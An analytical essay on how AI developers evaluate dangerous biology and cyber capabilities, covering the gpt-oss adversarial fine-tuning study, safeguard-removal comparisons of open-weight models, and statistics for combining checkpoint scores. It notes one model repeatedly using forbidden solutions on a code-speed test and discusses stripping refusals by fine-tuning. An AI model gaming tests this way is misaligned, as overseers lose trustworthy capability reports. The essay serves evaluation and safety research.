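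METR made 17 recommendations and marked six as urgent. Several concerned ProtocolQA, the only one of four biology tests on which o3 had not beaten the expert baseline. The result on that test could therefore decide whether a model counted as High. An earlier version had overstated what models could do, and OpenAI corrected it and retested all the models. METR also wanted training data that resembled ProtocolQA more closely, so OpenAI added the protocols with planted errors. Training on material so close to the test may raise the score more than it raises real laboratory skill, but overestimating a model's ability is the safer error in an evaluation meant to rule out High capability.

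OpenAI also described the assumed attacker more precisely, showed how some scores changed with more computation, and separated failures due to refusal from failures due to lack of skill. It rejected a proposal to apply "best of N" methods, which pick the best of several outputs, to all the tests. It had tried them in part and expected a full rerun to add little. It also kept ProtocolQA in its criteria despite a recommendation to drop it, because no other test gave the same information.

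OpenAI counts nine of METR's recommendations as adopted, while METR counts eight. They probably differ over METR's request for clear criteria for High, which METR considers only partly met. OpenAI told METR that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology but did not share them, explain them, or describe how it had registered them. METR would prefer fixed, published thresholds. As a compromise, it suggests that developers share any changes to the thresholds with the public or reviewers before running the tests.

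The missing criteria matter because gpt-oss scored above some expert baselines and below others. On tacit knowledge, the fine-tuned version's 75.7% is above the 63% of an expert at the 80th percentile but below the 80% that experts score when their most common answer counts as the group's answer. ProtocolQA's 54% baseline is described as the score of an 80th-percentile expert in the study, but as the expert consensus in the model card. Gpt-oss is far below 54% either way, but a reader can't tell how OpenAI would have treated a model that passed one kind of baseline and missed the other.

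### How much refusals hide in larger models

In *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025) published free software that compares open-weight models before and after their safeguards are removed. They tried it on five sizes of Meta's Llama-3, from 1 to 405 billion parameters, and five sizes of Alibaba's Qwen-2.5, from 0.5 to 72 billion. They removed the safeguards either by further training or by editing the weights directly, without training.

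Their measure of danger is a product:

effective dangerous capability = accuracy × compliance rate

Accuracy is the model's score on the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark, which has nearly 4,000 harmless multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. The compliance rate is the share of requests the model agrees to answer, out of 1,111 openly harmful ones in the same three fields. The safety gap is the increase in effective dangerous capability when the safeguards are removed.

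Llama-3's accuracy in biology rose from about 55% in the smallest model to about 85% in the largest. Removing the safeguards hardly changed accuracy, but it raised compliance with the harmful requests from typically less than 5% to as much as 95%.

Suppose, to simplify, that every model complied with 5% of requests before fine-tuning and 95% after. The gap would then be 0.90 times the model's accuracy, or about 0.50 for the smallest model and 0.77 for the largest. The gap grows with model size because larger models are more accurate, even though refusals fall by the same amount in every model.

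Testing only the original released models would have missed this growth. Their effective dangerous capability stayed below 0.05 at almost every size, so a 405-billion-parameter model would have seemed about as dangerous as one small enough to run on a phone. The exception was a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, which complied with harmful requests unusually often even with its safeguards in place.

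Like the refusal formula in the previous section, the measure assumes that a model is as good at the questions it refuses as at the ones it answers. Dombrowski and colleagues acknowledge that it will overstate the danger if models are worse at openly dangerous questions than at harmless ones. It also gives credit for guessing. A model that answered every question by picking among four options at random would get 25% right and score 0.25. Correcting for guesses lowers scores of 55% and 85% to about 40% and 80%, which widens the gap between small and large models.

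Removing safeguards through further training usually lowered the quality of answers to 100 harmless trivia questions by 10 to 30 percentage points, with smaller losses in larger models. Removing them by changing the weights directly caused almost no loss. An evaluator who tried only further training could mistake the damage it caused for a limit on what an attacker can get from the model. The 405-billion-parameter model was too large for the researchers' hardware to make the direct change, so they trained a compressed copy of it separately.

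They also caution that two model families are too few to establish a general pattern, and that neither family had safeguards designed to survive fine-tuning. Unlike the gpt-oss study, the toolkit doesn't try to make a model more skilled, so its results show how much capability refusals hide but understate the worst an attacker could do.

By mid-2025, few developers of leading open-weight models had published even this much. Dombrowski and colleagues found much the same gaps at Meta, Alibaba and DeepSeek as the earlier survey by Bowen and colleagues. As far as they could tell, neither Meta nor Alibaba had tried to remove their models' safeguards before testing.

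### The attacker an evaluator assumes

An adversarially fine-tuned version, often called a worst case, is only the worst that one team could produce with a certain amount of time, data and computing power. OpenAI's conclusion about gpt-oss depends on the assumptions that its researchers were at least as skilled as likely attackers, that they allowed for a large enough budget, that later techniques will add little, and that the comparison models are safe enough to serve as a standard.

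The assumption about skill is plausible because OpenAI used the same training software that it uses for its own reasoning models, which few attackers could match. But many outsiders can keep working on published weights for years, and one of them may find an approach the researchers missed. Wallace and colleagues list several approaches they did not pursue fully. Their training dataset was small and included no examples of previously unknown flaws in real software. Their agents used basic tools, although other researchers had got better results from systems in which one agent delegates work to others.

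A failed attempt to raise a score is also hard to interpret. The cybersecurity training may have added little because gpt-oss had no hidden skill to bring out, or because the training was poorly suited to the task. An evaluator could check this by applying the same training to a model known to have a hidden skill. If the training failed to bring out that skill, its failure to raise gpt-oss's score would be weak evidence that gpt-oss was safe.

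The study assumes an attacker who has technical expertise, good infrastructure, specialist data and at least a million dollars' worth of computing time, but who could not train a model like gpt-oss from scratch. Yet the computing time used to train gpt-oss-120b would also cost a seven-figure sum. OpenAI reports that training took 2.1 million hours on Nvidia's H100 chips, which comes to $4.2 million at an assumed price of $2 an hour. Such an attacker mainly lacks the knowledge, data and failed experiments behind the final run.

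That budget seems generous for a lone criminal but small for a government, which could perhaps train its own model and so might gain little from gpt-oss. An organisation with good intentions is a harder case. METR gives the example of a biology start-up that retrains the model extensively and publishes the new weights, and notes that this falls outside OpenAI's assumed attacker. The start-up could have better biological data than OpenAI.

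Many open-weight models can already be downloaded with their refusals removed, so one capable group can fine-tune a model that thousands of novices can then use. An evaluator testing whether a model crosses a threshold for helping novices therefore has to assume a skilled trainer and an unskilled user. A study that had novices do the fine-tuning too would greatly understate the risk.

### Techniques that come later

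If someone finds a better way to bring out a closed model's abilities, the developer can test the model again and tighten its safeguards. Published weights stay in circulation, and the developer can't add to the safety margin they had at release. Suppose an adversarially fine-tuned version scores 50% on a test with a cutoff of 60%, and better tools and prompts add 4 points a year. It would reach the cutoff in two and a half years, even if the published weights never changed.

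The gpt-oss study offers some evidence that the remaining gains are small. On the tacit-knowledge test, the researchers had many copies of the model answer each question and took the most common answer, which didn't improve the score. OpenAI had also removed hazardous biology from the pretraining data and cut several other biology datasets by about half, but gpt-oss did about as well in biology as o4-mini, a model of similar general ability whose biology data hadn't been cut this way. Wallace and colleagues take this as a sign that an attacker might not gain much quickly by putting biology texts back.

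That is one comparison between two models that differ in other ways, and the same paper lists further pretraining as a possible source of extra capability. OpenAI also says its cybersecurity scores are probably lower bounds, because better tools could raise them substantially. The study's results are therefore better read as an estimate of what a strong team could achieve in the summer of 2025 than as a "worst case". The developer should add a margin for later progress before comparing that estimate with a threshold.

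### Risk relative to existing models

OpenAI's comparison with o3 supports a claim about absolute risk. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below High, so a model weaker than o3 should be below High as well. The comparison with other open-weight models supports a claim about marginal risk, the danger the release adds beyond that of models attackers can already download.

The argument from o3 depends on OpenAI's judgement of o3, a model METR describes as close to the High threshold. In July 2025, a month before the gpt-oss release, OpenAI began treating a newer product, ChatGPT agent, as High in biology. Gpt-oss trailed o3 by 11 points on ProtocolQA and 6.5 on TroubleshootingBench, which leaves some room for error. On the other two tests, the gap was about 1 point or less. If OpenAI had later decided that o3 was High, those two tests would not have justified rating gpt-oss any lower.

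The models OpenAI used to judge the marginal risk of gpt-oss changed during the evaluation. At first the main comparison was with DeepSeek R1-0528, and SecureBio found that the fine-tuned gpt-oss generally did better than that model. Then two Chinese companies released Qwen3 Thinking and Kimi K2. OpenAI added both and concluded that gpt-oss did not significantly advance the state of the art among open-weight models. The evidence for that conclusion would have been weaker a few weeks earlier, even with the same gpt-oss weights.

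Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned only gpt-oss and tested rival models without fine-tuning or browsing. This comparison overstates gpt-oss's advance over its rivals, so a rival that still matches it is strong evidence for OpenAI's conclusion. Qwen3 Thinking, for example, scored 76.8% on the long-form questions, against 71.5% for the fine-tuned gpt-oss.

On TroubleshootingBench, even the safety-trained gpt-oss scored 23.0%, significantly better than the best rival's 18.4%. Fine-tuning the rivals might have narrowed that gap, but nobody knows by how much. OpenAI's own summary accepts that gpt-oss may add a small amount of biological capability to what open-weight models already offer.

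A standard based on existing models becomes easier to pass as those models improve. Wallace and colleagues warn that a series of releases, each only slightly ahead of the last, could carry open-weight models past the High or even the Critical threshold without any one release looking like a large step. Developers could also end up justifying their releases by pointing to each other's. The rivals in this case offered little independent reassurance, since DeepSeek had published no safety evaluations. A marginal comparison can show that holding back one model would achieve little, but not that the models already available are safe. To show that, the developer needs an absolute threshold that stays the same as other models improve.

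### When closed models need the same tests

Someone who steals a closed model's weights can retrain it as freely as someone who downloads an open model. Tests of closed models should often assume a stronger attacker than tests of open ones, because anyone able to steal weights from a well-defended company probably has money and technical staff. A seven-figure training budget may be a generous assumption for a criminal using gpt-oss, but it could be too low for a government that has stolen a closed model's weights.

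Fine-tuning services, which let customers train a closed model without seeing its weights, create a more limited risk. The customer can use only the training methods on offer, and the developer can inspect the data and the resulting model. A realistic test therefore has to fine-tune the model through the service, with its checks switched on, because fine-tuning the weights directly would overstate what a customer could do.

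Evaluators should also test the effects of fine-tuning on harmless data. Dombrowski and colleagues built their toolkit to cover customers who accidentally weaken a model's refusals while fine-tuning it for ordinary purposes, which earlier research had found to be possible. Checking the training data for harmful examples would not catch this, so the developer also needs to test the fine-tuned model before the customer can use it.

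Adversarial fine-tuning is expensive, and a developer can sometimes tell in advance that it won't change the decision. If a helpful-only version already scores above the cutoff, more training can only confirm the result. If it scores 40 points below, and similar training has never added more than 10, the developer can reasonably skip it. A model between these cases needs the training, particularly when ruling out dangerous capability would justify weaker protection for the weights. The gains on gpt-oss are a poor guide to how wide that middle range is, because they come from one model that had already been through extensive RL. A model with less RL could gain more.

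## Combining scores from several versions: the maximum and its alternatives

An evaluator who tests several versions of a model still needs one conclusion about each kind of risk. The versions rarely get the same scores, so the conclusion can depend on how the evaluator combines the scores.

### Six rules applied to the same scores

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer tests three versions from one training run and treats a score below 50 as ruling out a dangerous capability:

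| Version | Biology | Cybersecurity | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early helpful-only version | 52 | 38 | 30 |
| Middle checkpoint | 41 | 54 | 35 |
| Release candidate | 46 | 47 | 44 |

The simplest rule is to use only the release candidate's scores, because that is the version customers will get. All three scores are below 50, so the developer can rule out all three capabilities. Averaging the scores across versions gives about 46, 46 and 36, which leads to the same conclusion.

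The maximum rule takes the highest score in each domain (52, 54 and 44), so the developer can rule out only the autonomy risk. No version scored above 50 in both biology and cybersecurity, so the combined scores don't match any model the developer had.

An evaluator can also take the highest score on each subtask. Suppose the autonomy score is the average of two subtasks, on which the early version scored 20 and 40, the middle checkpoint 52 and 18, and the release candidate 36 and 52. The highest score on each subtask is 52, so the combined autonomy score is also 52. The developer could no longer rule out autonomy, even though no single version's autonomy score was above 44. A maximum per subtask is never lower than a maximum per domain, and it is higher whenever no single version has the highest score on every subtask.

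Another rule is to extrapolate the trend. A straight line fitted to the three scores in each column and extended one step past the release candidate gives about 40 for biology, 55 for cybersecurity and 50 for autonomy. With these scores, the developer could rule out only biology. The trend is most useful for judging what a later update might be able to do, but three scores are a weak basis for it. If each has a standard error of 4 points, the projected score has a standard error of about 6. Part of the slope may also reflect the difference between the helpful-only version and the other two.

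Finally, the developer can show all the scores to experts and let them judge. The experts might suspect that the release candidate scored lower in biology than the early version only because it refused some questions. A refusal rate of about 12% would explain the gap. None of the other rules takes such reasons into account. But two groups of experts could reach different conclusions from the same scores, and a group that wanted to release the model could probably find a reason to discount any high score.

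### How testing more versions raises the maximum

When every score contains some error, the highest score is likely to be one that luck pushed up. Statisticians call this the winner's curse.

Suppose six checkpoints all have a true score of 46, and each measured score has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 4 points. The largest of six such errors averages 1.27 standard deviations, so the expected maximum is 46 + 1.27 × 4, or about 51. Each checkpoint has an 84.13% chance of scoring below 50. The chance that at least one scores above 50 is therefore 1 − 0.8413⁶, or 64.5%.

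On the other hand, the maximum rule almost never misses a dangerous model. If the true score is 54, a single test gives a result below 50 in 16% of cases, but all six do so only about once in 63,000. The table shows how both kinds of error change with the number of checkpoints:

| Checkpoints tested | Average maximum (true score 46) | Chance of a false alarm (true score 46) | Chance of a miss (true score 54) |
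|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 46.0 | 16% | 16% |
| 3 | 49.4 | 40% | 0.4% |
| 6 | 51.1 | 64.5% | 0.002% |
| 10 | 52.2 | 82% | practically 0 |
| 20 | 53.5 | 97% | practically 0 |

In practice, the errors are often correlated, because the checkpoints answer the same questions and the same grader scores their answers. If the questions happen to be easy for this model, all six scores rise together. With a correlation of 0.5 between any two errors, the expected maximum of the six falls to 49.6 and the chance of a false alarm to 45%, while the chance of a miss rises to about 1%. If the errors were perfectly correlated, testing six checkpoints would be no better than testing one.

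If the six checkpoints are equally capable and their errors are independent, the mean is a much better guide than the maximum. Its standard deviation is 4/√6, or about 1.6 points, so the chances of a false alarm and of a miss are each 0.7%. But the mean does badly when one checkpoint is much stronger than the rest. If five checkpoints had true scores of 46 and one had a true score of 58, the mean would fall below 50 in 89% of cases, while the maximum would exceed 50 in 99%.

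The choice between the two therefore depends on how much of the variation between checkpoints is noise. Testing each checkpoint several times helps to estimate this and makes the maximum more reliable. If the error comes entirely from chance in the model's answers, averaging four runs per checkpoint halves it to 2 points. The chance of a false alarm with six checkpoints then drops from 64.5% to 13%, and misses remain extremely unlikely.

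### Retesting the winner

A remedy that needs fewer test runs is to retest only the highest-scoring checkpoint and keep only the new result. In the example with a true score of 46, that checkpoint averages 51 on the first test and 46 on the second. Because both scores must now exceed 50, the chance of a false alarm falls from 64.5% to about 10%.

A single retest also brings back the 16% chance of missing a model with a true score of 54. Averaging four fresh runs reduces that chance to 2.3%, and the chance of a false alarm is about 1.5%. The evaluator has to leave the original score out of this average, or the result will still contain part of the bias.

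Fresh runs on the same questions correct only for luck in the model's answers. A checkpoint that scored highest because the questions happened to suit it will probably do well on them again. Removing that bias requires new questions, which may be hard to write for a specialised virology test. When several checkpoints have similar scores, retesting the top two or three is also safer, since the top scorer may not be the strongest.

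When retesting is too expensive, the evaluator can widen the margin of error instead. To show with 95% confidence that one checkpoint's true score exceeds 50, the measured score must be at least 1.645 standard deviations higher, which is 56.6 in this example. If that checkpoint was the best of six, the Bonferroni correction divides the 5% allowance for error by six, and the measured score must be 2.39 standard deviations above 50, or about 59.6.

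An evaluator doesn't need this correction to rule out a capability. Suppose the evaluator requires all six checkpoints to score below 43.4, which is 1.645 standard deviations under the cutoff. A checkpoint with a true score of 50 would score that low by chance 5% of the time, and the chance that all six do can't be higher than that. Testing more versions therefore increases the risk of a false rule-in but not of a false rule-out.

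Statisticians and economists have developed more precise corrections. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (2026), which deals with the winner's curse in AI benchmarks, cites a 2024 paper on "inference on winners" by the economists Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) corrects a winning model's score by repeated resampling. In its simulations of models half a percentage point apart, the correction reduced the inflation in the winner's score, but it was still hard to tell which model was better. This matters less in a risk evaluation, where the evaluator mainly needs to know whether any version is above the cutoff.

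### Repeated attempts and pass@k

Choosing the best of several versions is different from giving one version several attempts, which is what pass@k measures. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

An evaluator doesn't know p and has to estimate pass@k from a limited number of attempts. With c successes in n attempts, the standard estimate is

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

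where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the share of all possible sets of k attempts that contain no success. With 3 successes in 10 attempts, for example, 21 of the 252 possible sets of five contain no success, so the estimated pass@5 is 1 − 21/252, or about 92%. In a test with several tasks, the evaluator calculates this for each task and averages the results.

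An attacker may be able to make several attempts, but usually has only one version of the model and doesn't benefit from the evaluator's tests of other versions. Suppose six checkpoints each have a 20% success rate on a task, and the evaluator gives each ten attempts. By luck alone, the highest-scoring checkpoint will succeed in about 37% of its attempts on average. Using 37% instead of 20% in the first formula raises pass@5 from 67% to 90%.

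When a task gives partial credit, evaluators can report the best score from several attempts. The best of five attempts averages 1.16 standard deviations above a typical attempt. If an evaluator takes the best of five attempts from each of six equally capable checkpoints and then reports the highest of those six results, the final score is the best of 30 attempts, which averages 2.04 standard deviations above a typical one.

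### How Anthropic combines scores

For Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, Anthropic compiled every checkpoint's scores into a report for its leaders, an approach it called conservative. It based its decision on the abilities of the release candidates and the trends it had seen during training, rather than on the highest score. Most of the results in its published system card came from the final models.

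In the February 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic again said that it compiled all scores, but it also published the maximum more openly. For each automated CBRN test, it reported the highest score from any checkpoint, whether safety-trained or helpful-only, to better estimate the upper limit of the model's abilities. It ran each autonomy test 30 times and in most cases reported the best result.

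Anthropic gave this as one reason not to worry much about technical faults in the autonomy tests, such as grading failures. The argument works for faults that lower a score, because one good run out of 30 is enough. But faults that raise a score are more likely to affect a maximum than an average. Anthropic found that Opus 4.6 had consistently used forbidden solutions in two parts of a test on making low-level code run faster. If the grader accepted one of these solutions, its score could become the published result.

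That test also shows how much a maximum can depend on the configuration. With experimental agent software, Opus 4.6 made the code run 427 times faster, above Anthropic's cutoff of 300 times. With the standard software, the speedup was less than half as large.

In September 2026, Anthropic described its process for Mythos 5.1 and did not mention compiling scores from every checkpoint. It generally tests several checkpoints, then bases its decision on the release candidate's capabilities and the trend leading up to them. Unless Anthropic says otherwise, as it does for several biology scores, the published results come from the final checkpoint. A reader comparing Mythos 5.1 with Opus 4.6 may therefore be comparing a final checkpoint's score with the highest score from any checkpoint.

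### The virology scores

Anthropic used two long virology tasks to test Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, each with one part on designing a workflow and one on laboratory protocols. The rule-out and rule-in cutoffs were 0.50 and 0.80. The published scores were:

| Task and measure | Claude Opus 4 | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Task 1, best of five attempts | 0.83 | 0.55 |
| Task 2, pass@5 | 0.720 | 0.635 |

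Only Opus 4's score on task 1 was above 0.80. The other three scores were in the middle range, so neither task ruled out the capability for Sonnet 4. Anthropic concluded only that Sonnet 4 was below the rule-in cutoff.

The best-of-five measure may have moved both models up a category on task 1. If single attempts had a standard deviation of 0.10 (an invented figure), the best of five would average about 0.12 above a typical attempt. The average attempt would then score about 0.71 for Opus 4, in the middle range, and 0.43 for Sonnet 4, low enough to rule the capability out. The best-of-five score is more relevant than the average if the attacker could recognise the best of five plans, which an expert probably could but a novice might not.

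For task 2, Anthropic reported the "performance ceiling" across the checkpoints it tested, so it used both repeated attempts and a maximum over versions. Sonnet 4's score of 0.635 also combined two kinds of version, because the main model had refused part of the task and Anthropic used a helpful-only version for that part. This resembles taking the maximum per subtask. The score is a reasonable estimate of what someone could get from the weights after removing the refusals, but it may not be the score of any single version.

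Anthropic later reported the best of five attempts for three newer models on both tasks:

| Model | Task 1 | Task 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.89 | 0.88 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.845 | 0.912 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.79 | 0.90 |

Opus 4.6 scored lower than Opus 4.5 on both tasks, although Anthropic considered it an upgrade in almost all respects. Part of the difference may be luck, or Anthropic may have tested more checkpoints of one model than the other. Anthropic described the score of 0.79 as "at" the threshold of 0.80 and did not treat the 0.01 shortfall as meaningful.

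### At least one pathogen or all ten

The rule for combining subtasks can also change a conclusion. In one of Anthropic's tests, a model must design DNA fragments for ten pathogens that would assemble correctly and get past the screening of DNA orders. For Opus 4, the threshold was met if the model's designs could evade several screening methods for at least one pathogen. Anthropic considered a model close to the threshold if its designs evaded at least one method and met most of the assembly criteria.

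By the time of Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reserved even its "low concern" label for models that met all five criteria for all ten pathogens on at least one screening method. Such a rule depends on the model's worst result across the pathogens, whereas a rule that requires only one pathogen depends on its best. Mythos 5.1 met the criteria for one pathogen, so it didn't reach the "low concern" level. Under the 2025 rule, the same result would apparently have been at least close to the threshold.

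Anthropic had reason to give this test less weight, because it increasingly doubted that a high score meant a design would work in a real laboratory and it planned to stop using the test.

### The costs of a miss and a false alarm

The main argument for the maximum rule is that missing a dangerous model is far worse than a false alarm. A false alarm can delay a release or lead to unnecessary safeguards, whereas a miss could leave a dangerous model without enough protection. How much worse a miss must be to justify the maximum rule depends on the alternative rule and on how common dangerous models are.

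Suppose every model has a true score of either 46 or 54, with both equally common. Compared with a single test, taking the maximum of six checkpoints lowers the chance of a miss by 16 percentage points and raises the chance of a false alarm by 49. The maximum is the better rule if a miss is more than about 3 times as bad as a false alarm. If only one model in ten has a true score of 54, a miss has to be more than about 28 times as bad.

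The argument for the maximum is weaker when the alternative is the mean of the same six scores. If all six checkpoints are equally capable and their errors are independent, the mean makes very few mistakes. Even if dangerous and safe models were equally common, a miss would have to be about 90 times as bad as a false alarm for the maximum to be the better rule. Someone who thinks a miss could lead to a pandemic may accept that ratio. But the case for the maximum is much stronger if checkpoints differ widely in true ability, because low scores from the weaker ones can pull the mean down enough to miss the dangerous one.

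Another argument is that an attacker who has the weights may be able to recover a skill that later training hid but did not erase. A high score from an earlier checkpoint is therefore a reason to try harder to elicit the same skill from the release candidate.

This argument has limits. Fine-tuning may not restore a skill that came from training on a separate branch, because the release candidate never had that training. Whether a skill can be recovered also matters less for people who can use only the product.

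### Composites and unfair comparisons

Taking the maximum in each domain can produce a set of scores that no single model achieved. In the example with three versions, this does little harm if biology and cybersecurity are separate risks. The developer needs a conclusion about each, and the maximum per domain doesn't imply that one model excels at both.

The objection is stronger for steps in a single attack. Suppose one version completes the first step 90% of the time and the second step 10% of the time, while another version does the reverse. If the steps are independent, each version completes the attack in 9% of attempts. Combining the best score for each step would give 81%. Someone who had both versions could get that result by switching between them, but customers normally receive only one. For tasks that need several skills together, the evaluator should run the whole task on each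 version before taking a maximum.

Maximums also make comparisons between model generations unfair if the developer tested more checkpoints of one generation than of the other. With equal ability and independent errors of 4 points, the maximum of three checkpoints averages 3.4 points above the true score, and the maximum of twelve averages 6.5. The generation with twelve would appear about 3 points better. For a fair comparison, a developer could take the maximum over the same number of checkpoints for each generation, or compare only the release candidates.

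Small changes in a test can have a similar effect. When Anthropic updated the software for a multiple-choice virology test, Opus 5's score fell from 0.59 to 0.55 and Mythos 5's rose from 0.56 to 0.59. This reversed the models' ranking, though Anthropic did not consider the differences meaningful. An evaluator who ran both versions of the test and kept each model's higher score would have reported 0.59 for both.

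### Choosing the most flattering score

Developers benefit from a high score on public leaderboards, so they have a reason to test many versions and publish the best. On Chatbot Arena, one such leaderboard, users compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. The leaderboard turns these votes into ratings with the Bradley–Terry model, which estimates each AI model's strength from its wins, losses and opponents' strength.

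Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that Chatbot Arena let some developers test several unreleased versions privately and publish only the score of the one they preferred. They counted 27 versions that Meta tested privately between January and March 2025, shortly before releasing Llama 4, and 10 that Google tested in the same period. They found another 16 from Meta on a separate leaderboard for models that handle images. Many of the researchers worked at Cohere, whose models compete on Chatbot Arena.

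The paper's argument is again the winner's curse. A rating based on a limited number of votes depends partly on luck, so the best of several ratings tends to be too high. In one of the paper's simulations, a weaker family of models overtook a stronger one because the weaker family's developer could test several versions while its rival could submit only one. The paper gives inconsistent figures for the gain from testing more versions, with about 100 points for 10 versions in one place and about 50 points for 20 in another.

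Singh and colleagues also tried this on the real leaderboard. They submitted two identical copies of Cohere's Aya-Vision-8B, which received ratings of 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B received ratings of 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena, which runs the leaderboard, denied favouring large companies and said that any developer could test as many versions as LMArena's system could handle. It objected that the simulated gain depended on how much variation the researchers had assumed between versions. Its own analysis found a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. It also pointed out that the confidence intervals of the two identical copies overlapped.

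The objection to the simulation is sound, because a wider assumed spread produces a larger maximum. But the overlapping intervals are consistent with the paper's argument. If they are 95% intervals, two identical copies of a model would score at least 17 points apart about a quarter of the time. A developer who always published the higher score would gain about 6 points on average without improving the model.

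*Feedback on Figure 7*, an unsigned note that makes the same case as LMArena in more detail, gives two reasons why testing more versions can raise the best score. One version may really be better, and helping developers find it is part of a benchmark's purpose. Or one may have been lucky, in which case its advantage shrinks as new votes come in. The 38-point gap between the two versions of Aya-Vision-32B is about 2.2 standard errors, so it probably reflects at least some real difference. If so, publishing the higher score is fair as long as the developer releases that version, but Singh and colleagues found no guarantee that the version on the leaderboard matched the one available to the public.

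LMArena announced that it would label a score provisional if the developer had tested more than 10 versions in parallel before release. The label would stay until the released model had received 2,000 new votes, which is a form of retesting the winner. Singh and colleagues wanted the leaderboard to go further by publishing every score, including those of private versions, and limiting how many versions a developer could test at once, for example to three.

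In a dangerous-capability test, the lowest score makes a model look safest. If six checkpoints have a true score of 54 and independent errors of 4 points, the lowest score averages about 49. The chance that at least one checkpoint scores below the cutoff of 50 is 64.5%, the same as the chance of a false alarm in the earlier example. A developer that could choose which of the six scores to publish could therefore usually make a dangerous model look safe. Chatbot Arena keeps collecting votes after a release, which gradually corrects a rating that was too high by chance, but a developer may never repeat a dangerous-capability test on the same model. A reader who sees one score also can't tell whether it was the only one or the lowest of six.

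## How the chosen score becomes a risk decision

A different score changes a developer's decision only if the new score falls on the other side of a cutoff and the developer would then add protections it doesn't already have. On some tests of Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, a slightly better or worse checkpoint would have led to the same conclusion. For example, both models beat human experts on 17 of 33 questions about bioweapons, and Anthropic had set its cutoff at 27. On a virology test with images, even the previous model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had passed the expert average that served as the cutoff.

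The overall decision on the two models in May 2025 was closer. Anthropic had released all its earlier models under its baseline protections, AI Safety Level 2 (ASL-2), which include training a model to refuse dangerous requests and guarding its weights against opportunistic theft. When it released Opus 4, Anthropic explained that the stricter ASL-3 standard adds classifiers and defences against sophisticated attackers other than governments. No earlier model had needed ASL-3, so the test results could change which protections Anthropic applied.

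### The bioweapons planning trial

Part of the evidence came from the trial described earlier, in which groups of 8 to 10 outside contractors drafted plans for acquiring a bioweapon. The groups with Claude had a model with its safeguards removed and could use extended reasoning and research tools. Deloitte graded the plans with a detailed rubric.

| Group | Average score | Uplift |
|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 25% ± 13% | – |
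| With Claude Sonnet 4 | 42% ± 11% | 1.70 |
| With Claude Opus 4 | 63% ± 13% | 2.53 |

Every participant made at least one critical error. Anthropic estimated from its threat analysis that an uplift of up to 2.8 would keep the risk acceptable and that 5 or more would add significant risk. It set these limits for realistic trials. It considers a planning exercise much weaker evidence, because a real attacker also needs materials, persistence and practical skill, but it used similar limits to be cautious.

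*Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (Ho and Berg, 2025) points out that Anthropic doesn't explain where the limits came from, and that five times the control group's 25% would be 125%, which is impossible if scores stop at 100%. Anthropic gives a "raw uplift" of 0.8 as an alternative to the upper limit. If this means the difference between the two averages, the assisted group would have to average 105%. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic had registered a clearer criterion in advance, which was that an average of 80% in the assisted group would indicate ASL-3 capabilities. With a control average of 25%, that would be an uplift of 3.2.

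Uplift is a ratio, so it also depends on how well the control group does. If the controls had averaged 22.5% instead of 25%, Opus 4's uplift would have been exactly 2.8. The rubric had a larger effect. Anthropic first reported an uplift of about 2.1 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but the figure was 1.53 under Deloitte's updated rubric. If the later results had been higher under the old rubric by the same proportion, uplift would have been about 3.5 for Opus 4 and 2.3 for Sonnet 4.

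The largest effect may come from giving participants a safety-trained version instead of a helpful-only one. Anthropic tested this in a similar trial with 24 novices. One group was the control, one used a helpful-only model, and one used a safeguarded model with a tool that applied a known jailbreak. The helpful-only group did significantly better than the other two. The safeguarded group did about as well as the controls, even though it had an extra day because of technical problems. A trial that tested only the safeguarded model would have found little or no uplift. Anthropic warns that other jailbreaks may damage a model's answers less than this one did.

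Few developers run such trials. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025), a comparison of seven companies, lists one for Anthropic and none for the others. How well planning scores predict success in a laboratory is also uncertain. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes an eight-person laboratory trial from 2024 that used basic protocols. It found no sign of uplift, but the participants without Claude also did surprisingly well, so the tasks may have been too easy to reveal any benefit.

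### What the margins of error could mean

Anthropic doesn't define the ± figures in the planning trial. They could be the standard deviation among participants, the standard error of each average, or a 95% margin of error, which is how Anthropic seems to use the sign elsewhere in the same system card. Which meaning is correct affects whether the trial rules out an uplift above 2.8.

Suppose the figures are standard deviations and each group had nine people. The standard error of the control average is then 13/√9, or 4.33 points, and so is that of the Opus 4 average. For a ratio of two averages, it is best to work with logarithms. The standard error of the logarithm of Opus 4's uplift is about

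√((4.33/25)² + (4.33/63)²) = 0.1865

The 95% interval runs from 2.53 divided by e^(1.96 × 0.1865), or 1.44, to 2.53 multiplied by it. Most of the uncertainty comes from the control group, whose error is large relative to its low average. The same method gives these intervals for the three readings:

| Meaning of ± | Uplift from Opus 4 | Uplift from Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation among nine participants | 1.8 to 3.6 | 1.2 to 2.5 |
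| 95% margin of error | 1.4 to 4.4 | 0.9 to 3.0 |
| Standard error | 0.8 to 7.6 | 0.5 to 5.3 |

With a rougher method that treats the error as symmetrical, the ranges in the first row become about 1.6 to 3.4 for Opus 4 and 1.0 to 2.3 for Sonnet 4.

The standard-error reading is unlikely. It would imply a standard deviation of 39 points in a control group that averaged 25%, so most of the controls would have scored close to zero and a few close to 100%. The trial of Claude 3.7 Sonnet is stronger evidence against this reading, because one of its groups scored 57% ± 20%. Anthropic doesn't give the size of that group, but its other trials used groups of eight or more. If 20 were the standard error for a group of eight, the standard deviation would be about 57 points, but eight scores between 0 and 100% that average 57% can't have a standard deviation above about 53. A larger group would imply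 an even larger standard deviation.

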